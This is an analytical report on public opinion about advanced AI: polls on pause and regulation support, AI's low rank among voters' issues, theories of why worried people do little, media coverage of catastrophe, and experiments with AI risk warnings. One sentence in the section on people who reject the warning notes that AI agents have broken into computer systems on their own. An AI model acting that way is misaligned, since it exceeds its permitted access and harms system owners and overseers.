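The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a larger survey of 2,000 US adults, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is the margin for a simple random sample of that size. The firm weighted its results, so the real margin must be wider, and with Annenberg's design effect it would be about 2.8 points. The firm describes its respondents as randomly selected, but it reached some of them through a panel of volunteers, and a random selection of volunteers is not necessarily representative of US adults.

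Before answering, respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI that do not yet exist, including their benefits and risks: "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many fields, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. Reading these descriptions made their answers better informed than most people's, but also less typical of a public that has never read them.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies could prove it safe. The 64% is almost the same as the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's survey eight months later. In both questions, people could support a halt without giving up regulated development. When they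 had to choose between the two, only 21% chose the ban. Together, the surveys suggest that support for a pause depends largely on the alternatives offered.

Some respondents to the survey also agreed with incompatible statements. Respondents rated each approach to AI separately, so they could support several. Among people who work in AI, who know the subject better than most, 52% supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development had the most support in that group, so at least 52% must have supported it too. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people supported both.

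The sponsor's summary is selective in reporting that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That is the share who wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette put 17% of adults in the group content for expert-level AI to go ahead either as fast as possible or through normal business processes, which are arguably closer to the status quo. The 56% who wanted expert-level AI halted until proven safe, or never built, still outnumber that group by more than three to one.

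Both sponsors' surveys seem reliable on the direction of opinion but less so on the exact percentages. Reuters/Ipsos, which has no stake in the matter, also found a large majority for safety when it made respondents choose between safety and a lead over other countries. The percentages are least reliable for specific policies such as a pause.

### Whether AI comes to mind unprompted

Open questions avoid suggesting answers. Researchers have found that far fewer people mention the fear that AI could cause human extinction when asked an open question than endorse it when prompted.

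*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a Rethink Priorities study, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

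A year earlier, YouGov had asked people to pick up to three possible causes from a list. About 17% picked AI, more than named it in Elsey and Moss's open question, while only 38% picked climate change, fewer than named it there. People seem to have picked fewer causes from YouGov's list than they wrote down for Elsey and Moss. That would lower every figure, which makes the higher one for AI more notable. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may find extinction by AI plausible once somebody mentions it, without ever thinking of it themselves, which would make the concern shallow. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, in which case open questions would underestimate the concern.

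AI does even worse when people can pick only one cause. In Rethink Priorities' US poll of April 2023, which also used a list, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction and 42% picked nuclear war. The same poll found that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, although YouGov had found shortly before that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People can sincerely say they are concerned about extinction even if they rarely think about it.

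These results are now old. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans a similar open question four times, with 300 people in the latest survey. Otto, writing for the group, reports that the share who named AI among their three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which he does not date. The count includes answers of "robots" or "computers" but not "technology".

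Otto has doubts about his own method because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. He does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself, but he believes that awareness is clearly rising, and the figures mostly support him. With 300 people in each survey, chance could easily explain the step from 12% to 15%, but is unlikely to explain the step from 15% to 24%, and very unlikely to explain the whole rise. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. If they have come into contact with AI faster than other Americans, awareness among the wider public will have risen less. About three-quarters of the participants still did not name AI, and Otto thinks a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction remains unlikely.

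### AI's place among other issues

The gap between how dangerous people think AI is and how high they rank it as an issue is clearest in a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The magazine calculated that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

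AI also ranked low in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey from 11 to 14 June that used a different list of issues. Of 1,012 likely voters, 1% chose AI from a list of 16 as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% put it second. The cost of living was first or second for 46%, political corruption for 29% and climate change and the environment for 6%. In the invented district of 100,000 adults, 7% wanted stricter regulation and also ranked AI among their most important issues. The shares ranking AI highly in the two surveys are lower, at 4% in this one and 6% in the other, and may include a few people who want AI left alone.

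The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. People can predict this about the country without intending to change their own priorities.

AI ranks low even when surveys list more issues. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-leaning polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other. The June 2026 article does not give the survey's dates. A slide deck by Blue Rose Research (2026) uses a survey of 6,265 people from 8 and 9 December 2025, which may be the same one. If so, the ranking predates almost all of the events of 2026. A fast rise is also easier from a very low starting point than near the top.

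The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how the public sees AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that they considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that people across 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing problem.

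All these rankings predate the incidents of July to September 2026. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, warns against treating such figures as fixed. He points out that polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. If he is right, AI's low rank in June is a poor guide to its rank after a shock.

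One series, Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, does continue past July. Every month Gallup asks a random sample of Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. The relevant category, "advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% in May, June and July, and 1% in August and September. In a sample of 1,200, that is a change from fewer than 6 people to between 6 and 18. The category had also reached 1% in April, before any of the incidents, and it covers all technology. The two months at 1% are therefore thin evidence of a real rise, and hardly anyone named AI throughout this period.

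Answers to the question can change with events. Gallup (2026) shows that the figure for war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, and that immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February. AI had no similar rise. But Navigator Research found by October that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, so the issue has probably become somewhat more important to people who hear it mentioned.

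Gallup's categories could hide some concern about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment". But only 1% of Americans named unemployment or jobs in July, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would still have been below 2%.

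## Why people worried about a distant risk do little

The Argument's June 2026 survey found that most voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct still rank other issues above it. Another warning is unlikely to change their priorities, because they already believe the danger is real. Social scientists have several explanations for this kind of inaction, but they developed most of them by studying voting, the environment or climate change, so each needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to AI.

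### Leaving it to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups with a shared interest usually fail to act on it. Safer AI would benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person gains most by leaving the work to others. Olson expected exceptions in small groups, where each contribution makes a visible difference, and in organisations that offer members something non-members can't get, such as a trade union's insurance.

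William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put a related idea into a formula in 1968 to explain why people vote. A person acts if

p × B + D > C

where *p* is the chance that this person's act decides the outcome, *B* is the benefit of the outcome, *D* is the satisfaction of acting whatever happens, and *C* is the cost. The figures below are invented, and apply the rule to one person with two invitations.

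| | March for a global AI treaty | Council vote on a data centre nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the outcome (*p*) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 |
| Benefit to this person (*B*) | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| *p* × *B* | $0.01 | $50 |
| Satisfaction of acting (*D*) | $20 | $20 |
| Cost in time and travel (*C*) | $100 | $40 |
| Decision | $20.01 is less than $100, so stay at home | $70 is more than $40, so go |

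The treaty is worth a hundred times as much to this person as the planning decision, but their chance of deciding the outcome is 500,000 times smaller. Convincing them that the danger is ten times worse would raise *p* × *B* only from one cent to ten. A campaign would do better to make the march easier to attend or more enjoyable, for instance by getting friends to come.

The result changes if the person also cares about other people. Suppose the treaty is worth $2 to this person for each of the world's eight billion people. That adds $16 billion to *B* and $160 to *p* × *B*, so the march is now worth $180.01 and the person goes. In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument about voting. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive but also gives more people a stake in the result, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Anyone who fears for humanity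 as a whole could therefore have good reason to march even if *p* is only 1 in 100 million. But at 1 in 10 billion, the $160 shrinks to $1.60. Nobody can estimate *p* for a treaty that several governments would have to accept, and a person who doubts that marches affect such decisions may reasonably treat it as zero.

Some of the best evidence that people leave protest to others comes from Hong Kong. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked students how many of their fellow students they thought would attend, then told a randomly selected group how many planned to. Students who learned that more planned to attend than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely to go.

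Olson's logic fits the small marches against AI, but it also implies that hardly anybody would vote. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election, although a single vote almost never decides one. Riker and Ordeshook added *D*, the satisfaction people get from acting, to the formula to account for this. The formula therefore relies heavily on *D*, but it doesn't explain why people get more satisfaction from acting on some causes than on others, or why *p* seems so small to them when the subject is AI.

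### Distance and competing worries

Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how remote something feels. It has four dimensions: distance in time, distance in space, whether the thing would happen to people like oneself, and how uncertain it is. According to the theory, people think about remote things in abstract terms, and abstract dangers give them less reason to act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment, measured two of these dimensions by asking people whether they agreed that climate change in 2050 would mostly affect people they did not know, and that they were uncertain about its effects.

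Most people who expect advanced AI do not think it is far off. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a representative 2023 US survey that asked people how many years away they thought it was. The median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for superintelligence. Because these medians exclude everyone who answered "never", they rule out distance in time as the reason for inaction only among people who expect such AI to arrive.

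AI does seem more remote in the social sense. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The contrast is greater for work. Brookings found that as of early 2025 only 31% of Americans and 28% of Britons were fairly or very worried about their own type of work, although about twice as many Americans had told Pew that they expected fewer jobs overall.

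It is less clear that making a danger feel closer would get people to act. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the research on climate change in 2023 and concluded that most people already see it as happening now and near them, and that studies do not consistently link this perception to action. If the same is true of AI, campaigns could make the risk feel closer without getting more people to act.

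The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Her early evidence came from Argentine farmers, who became less concerned about political risks as their concern about the climate grew, although the political risks had not changed.

The idea did badly in a much bigger test, the Covid-19 pandemic. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. In 2023, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues similarly found that people who became more worried about Covid did not become less worried about the climate, although the pandemic did draw attention away from it. Attention therefore appears limited in a way that worry is not. This fits the results of AI surveys better than Weber's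 original idea does, because many people say AI worries them but don't name it when a pollster allows only one or two issues.

### Doubt that acting would work

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, is mainly concerned about AI because it will take jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Neither distance nor other worries can easily explain his sense of powerlessness.

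Political efficacy is political scientists' term for the belief that one can influence politics. Internal efficacy is confidence in one's ability to understand politics and take part, and external efficacy is the belief that officials would respond. A person with little of either will put *p* in the formula close to zero, even for a planning vote that a few residents could sway.

Surveys suggest that many Americans feel as Theusch does. According to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority say they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

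Voters already distrusted both parties on AI before the summer's incidents and the autumn polls. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March, respondents trusted neither party to handle AI adequately (Washington Times, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave the Republicans a small lead on the issue. But *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026), based on a survey from 1 to 5 October, gave the Democrats a small lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither. Small leads in opposite directions suggest that neither party has established itself as the one voters trust on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump,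 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, a larger share than on any other policy it tested. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI cannot use their vote to reward one over the other on the issue.

But distrust does not always make people passive. The sociologist William Gamson argued in 1968 that people are easiest to mobilise when they distrust the government but believe they can influence it. On this view, the 67% could be good news for campaigners if enough of them thought they could win. The surveys measure distrust far better than they measure people's belief in their own influence. They also can't show whether people stay out of politics because they think taking part is pointless, or come to think so after staying out.

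Some people may never think of AI as a political problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes focus groups in which participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is a sensible response because the person who does it gets the benefits, whereas a campaign for better labour laws would also help people who took no part in it.

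### Misjudging what others want

People might also hold back because they wrongly think few others would join them. The clearest evidence of such a mistake is about the climate. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) used interviews from 2021 and 2022 with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but that on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would.

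This matters if people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they believe others do. In a separate US experiment by Andre and colleagues, telling people how many Americans were trying to fight global warming modestly raised the amount they gave to a climate charity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews other cases in which people misjudge one another's private views, including students who drink because they overestimate how comfortable their peers are with alcohol. It concludes that revealing what people really think is enough to change behaviour quickly.

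The Hong Kong experiment is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because students became less likely to march when they learned that more people would attend than they had expected. Perhaps donors take other people's donations as a sign that giving is normal, while protesters who expect a large crowd decide they aren't needed. Telling people that a majority wants AI regulated could make them more likely to act or less.

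*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) combines an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If people think others are more hostile to AI than they are, someone who wants it restrained should feel less alone, so misjudging others would be a poor explanation for passivity. However, the study was about using AI, and many people who like using it also want it regulated. A direct test would ask people what share of their country's population wants stricter rules, compare their guesses with the polls, and see whether correcting the guesses changed how many signed a petition.

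### How attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which enthusiastically expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and what benefits they would have to give up. They become discouraged or bored and lose interest. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

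Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it met three conditions: a minority suffers from it more than most people do, it results from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and it is not exciting enough to hold people's interest for long. AI clearly meets the second condition. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and they might lose something under strict rules. AI probably meets the first condition for now. The third is doubtful, since AI companies keep releasing new models and causing new incidents.

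Search data from before 2026 resemble the cycle on a small scale. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak at that time, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on them. However, Pew's yearly measure of concern about AI has barely changed since 2023. Downs's cycle may therefore describe how often people think about AI but not their opinion of it.

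Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, soon after the summer's incidents. By early October, the figures were 46% and 45%. Alarm may have started to fade within weeks, as Downs would expect, but some of the shift could be chance, and two surveys a month apart are too few to establish a cycle.

Downs observed that agencies and programmes set up at the height of public interest usually outlive it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, continued to enforce pollution rules long after that interest had faded. Campaigners may therefore need people's attention only until a law passes.

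### Three barriers to thinking about extinction

The explanations so far could apply to almost any public problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three barriers that would make people especially unresponsive to warnings of extinction: they avoid thoughts of death, they misunderstand exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. All three draw on research outside AI, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that the first or third operates for AI.

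The first barrier is based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The theory seemed well supported in 2010, when Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a moderately large average effect. Later, a replication project called Many Labs 4 repeated a classic experiment with about 2,200 participants at 21 sites. In the original, Americans who had written about their own death became more favourable to an essay praising their country. Many Labs 4 found no such effect, whether or not the theory's proponents had advised the site. Some of those proponents replied that the effect did appear at sites that had followed their advice and recruited enough people. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in separate experiments published in 2022.

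The replications therefore cast serious doubt on the theory's central claim. Even if that claim were sound, there is a large step from how people rate an essay to whether they will listen to a warning about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself says that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the effects of a nuclear war, successfully mobilised the public. It attributes this to many viewers having lived through the Second World War, which let them relate the film to their own lives. That would reconcile the film's success with the third barrier, but the film should still have failed if thoughts of mass death make people turn away.

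People who choose to hear about extinction can also change their minds about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard University. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience was hardly typical, since its median estimate started at 50%, and anyone who wanted to avoid the topic would have stayed away. The event therefore shows only that some people do not avoid the topic.

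Psychologists have much better evidence for the second barrier. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After a year, it will be eight hours. Someone who expects the same seven-hour gain every year will predict 22 hours after three years, but nine doublings give 512. In many experiments, people underestimate exponential growth in this way, and this can affect their political views. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that helping Americans understand exponential growth increased their support for social distancing.

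Public opinion on AI shows the same mistake less clearly. In 2023, people who expected superintelligence thought it was only five years away, and in February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. People may still underestimate the pace, since they can sense that something is moving fast without being able to calculate how fast. But anyone who already thinks AI is moving too quickly can ask for a slowdown without doing that calculation.

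Research on memory suggests the third barrier, a lack of personal relevance. In a 1977 experiment, Timothy Rogers and colleagues found that people remembered adjectives better after judging whether the words described themselves. The experiment did not test whether personal relevance makes people more likely to act politically. In the early 1990s, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of research and found that self-interest usually has only a weak influence on people's political opinions, except when the stakes are large and clear.

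In the paper's tests of campaign messages, those about jobs and children did better than those about extinction. This is consistent with the barrier but does not isolate it, because extinction may also have seemed less likely or harder to prevent. Other results in the paper are harder to reconcile with the barrier. Jobs are among the most personal of AI's risks, yet the focus groups seldom connected them to politics. The paper also describes a segment of the public, the "World Guardians", who tend to think their own jobs are fairly safe and worry about future generations instead. They vote and sign petitions more than most people. The researchers chose this group partly for its high civic activity, so its behaviour cannot show how concern for others affects an average person, but a personal stake is clearly not essential.

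### What people who reject the warning say

These explanations all assume that people accept the danger but fail to respond to it. Rethink Priorities instead asked people who rejected the warning why they did so. In 2023 it showed the Center for AI Safety's statement to 1,101 Americans recruited through the website Prolific. Of these, 342 disagreed, and the researchers sorted their written explanations by theme, sometimes counting one answer under several themes.

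| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the largest group of answers objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and others thought climate change was more urgent. They did not necessarily oppose action on AI. Younger people gave answers of this kind more often than older people (43% against 28%). Only about 80 people, 7% of everyone in the survey, wrote that AI would not cause extinction, although others may have believed it without saying so.

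Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that a danger from AI needed no attention until it arrived. One remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another could not get Apple's voice assistant to take down a text message reliably. It was easier to think this way in 2023 than it is now that AI agents have broken into computer systems on their own.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones when asked. The sample was not weighted to match the population, and it leaves out people who agree with the warning but do nothing, the group at the centre of the mobilisation gap. The answers are still useful because they rarely resemble the psychological barriers. Most were arguments about priorities, likelihood and timing, which somebody could try to answer.

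### Inaction as a reasonable judgement

A simpler possibility is that people have considered the danger, decided that it is unlikely or that experts should deal with it, and gone back to problems they can do something about. Several surveys support the idea that people think the danger is unlikely. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that the Swedish public judged transformative developments in AI to be unlikely, and that people who considered themselves knowledgeable had a slight tendency to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later than others did. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which most participants disagreed with extreme negative views of AI. In the ABC poll of October 2026, two-thirds of Americans did not call the risk of extinction high.

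Whether "unlikely" justifies doing nothing depends on what probability people have in mind. David Moss of Rethink Priorities reports that in an earlier survey 13% of people put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero and about 30% put it between 0% and 4%, but the median answer was 15%. Few people would board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing. Respondents may not have meant the number literally, since people struggle to put figures on rare events and may say 15% when they mean "probably not". If they did mean it, low probability cannot be their reason for staying passive. It also cannot explain why voters who call extinction likely still rank other issues higher.

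People are only partly willing to leave AI to experts. Navigator Research found in October that independent experts were the group Americans would most trust to regulate AI. But the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), which draws on national and battleground surveys, reports that Americans think public opinion should have more influence. People can want experts to write the safety rules and still want a say in whether there are any. Leaving the matter to experts would be reasonable if they were already responsible for it, but responsibility rests mostly with the government and the companies, and majorities have little confidence in either.

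The view that passivity reflects a reasonable judgement is most convincing when that judgement is about the value of acting, not the size of the danger. A person can think AI is quite likely to end in disaster, believe that no march or letter would make a difference, and reasonably do something else. This judgement leads to the same behaviour as low political efficacy, and a survey that asks only about worry cannot separate the two. An experiment could do so by asking worried people to take a specific action, giving them good evidence that it might succeed, and counting how many do it. Those who had judged that acting was unlikely to work should become more willing to act, whereas people who avoid the subject or have no attention to spare for it would mostly ignore the request.

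## What media warnings of catastrophe do to opinion

Warnings that AI could kill or disempower humanity appear in media stories and campaign messages. Campaigners have worked hard to spread them, hoping that alarmed people will press for regulation. Some critics fear that the warnings distract from the harm AI already does. Both groups assume that the warnings reach many people and change their views.

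### How much AI news is about catastrophe

Only a small share of AI news deals with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk.

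| Harm or risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Effects on the mind, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Abusive, violent or otherwise dangerous content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

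An article can count in several rows. Existential risk accounts for about 2.8% of all the AI articles in the collection. A language model sorted the articles and made many mistakes, but in each broad category the researchers kept, it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders found. Even if it missed three in ten mentions of existential risk, the 7.2% would rise only to about 10%. A bigger weakness is that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links.

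Counts that use broader categories can make catastrophe look more prominent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, put 20% of US articles that reported a harm under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that covers human extinction but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get round. Right-leaning US outlets wrote more about extinction, and left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak safeguards. In the 27-country count, too, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often (9.1% against 6.8%). Yet by October 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risk of extinction high. Either the coverage has changed since 2024 or people's views on extinction depend on more than how often media on their side mention it.

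The amount of AI news has changed much more clearly than the share about catastrophe. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found that media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch and that articles linked AI more closely with danger. Pew recorded its only large rise in concern during the same period. The news may have caused some of that rise, but millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time. The open letter calling for a six-month pause also appeared in this period, in March 2023. When the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May, CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline".

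North American news about AI is more cautious than news about AI elsewhere, but it is not unusually gloomy by North American standards. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to identify the lesson of articles published by 12 large English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. Cautionary lessons were 15 percentage points more common in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. But North American news was more negative in general. An estimated 33% of its articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all. Adjusting for tone reduced the 15-point gap to five points.

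Studies of individual newspapers also find little emphasis on distant catastrophe. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) found that three leading US dailies stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Counting explicit warnings can miss some of the alarm, though, because journalists also convey it through comparisons. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of three newspapers that all compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

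The two large counts end in autumn 2024, long before the incidents of July to September 2026 and the calls from laboratory heads for a slower pace, so catastrophe may well take up more of the news now. But its share of AI news has not necessarily grown, because other AI coverage grows as well. The OECD, which monitors media reports of AI incidents, has noted that incidents were getting more attention but making up a smaller share of all AI news.

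### What people look up

Google searches give some idea of which stories make people curious. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares worldwide searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the media reported the deaths of a man in Belgium, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California who had confided in chatbots. The rise in August 2025 was by far the largest. Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed close to zero even after the warnings of 2023, rose at the same time. A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" that month seems to have been a side effect of the same news.

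The timing suggests that these deaths got more people interested in regulation than the warnings of extinction had, possibly because the reports named a product and a company, so readers could easily see what a regulator might do. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models also took effect in August 2025 and may account for some of the searches. Google also scales each chart to its highest point, so a line close to zero can still represent a fair number of searches. And someone afraid of extinction might type "will AI take over" instead. The paper warns that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting engagement.

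### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. The best-known theory of how such messages work is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992. According to Witte, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the message is manipulative.

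Witte's theory predicts that smokers who believe cigarettes cause cancer and think they can quit will try to, while those who think quitting is hopeless may stop reading the warnings. Warnings that AI could end humanity describe an extreme threat but often include little about what readers could do, so the theory predicts that they will produce a lot of denial.

Research on fear appeals in general only partly supports that prediction. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it did not. The researchers found no circumstances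 in which fear appeals backfired. But in 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. They counted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to respond.

Peters and colleagues' result is less certain because it rests on only six studies. Still, the two reviews are compatible if fear can change people's opinions without offering them a remedy, but changes their behaviour only when it comes with one. Most of the experiments in both reviews were about health, where people can usually follow the advice on their own. Nobody can regulate AI alone, so a warning about AI has to convince people both that the danger is real and that politics works.

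In one climate study, a warning backfired. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2011 that people who strongly believed the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading an article with a dire ending. An article that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on warnings about AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 people through the website Prolific for three studies: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation,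 five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in subject but not style.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is what would result if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the rest kept the same answer. When the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the average rose by 0.31, which is a smaller rise relative to the length of the scale. After correction for the many comparisons in the studies, that rise was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Reading five such headlines therefore seems to shift opinion, but only modestly.

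An Oxford master's student tested the effect of whole articles on 1,200 Americans, probably in the summer of 2023. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and a control group read none. The first article focused on the risks, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The first raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

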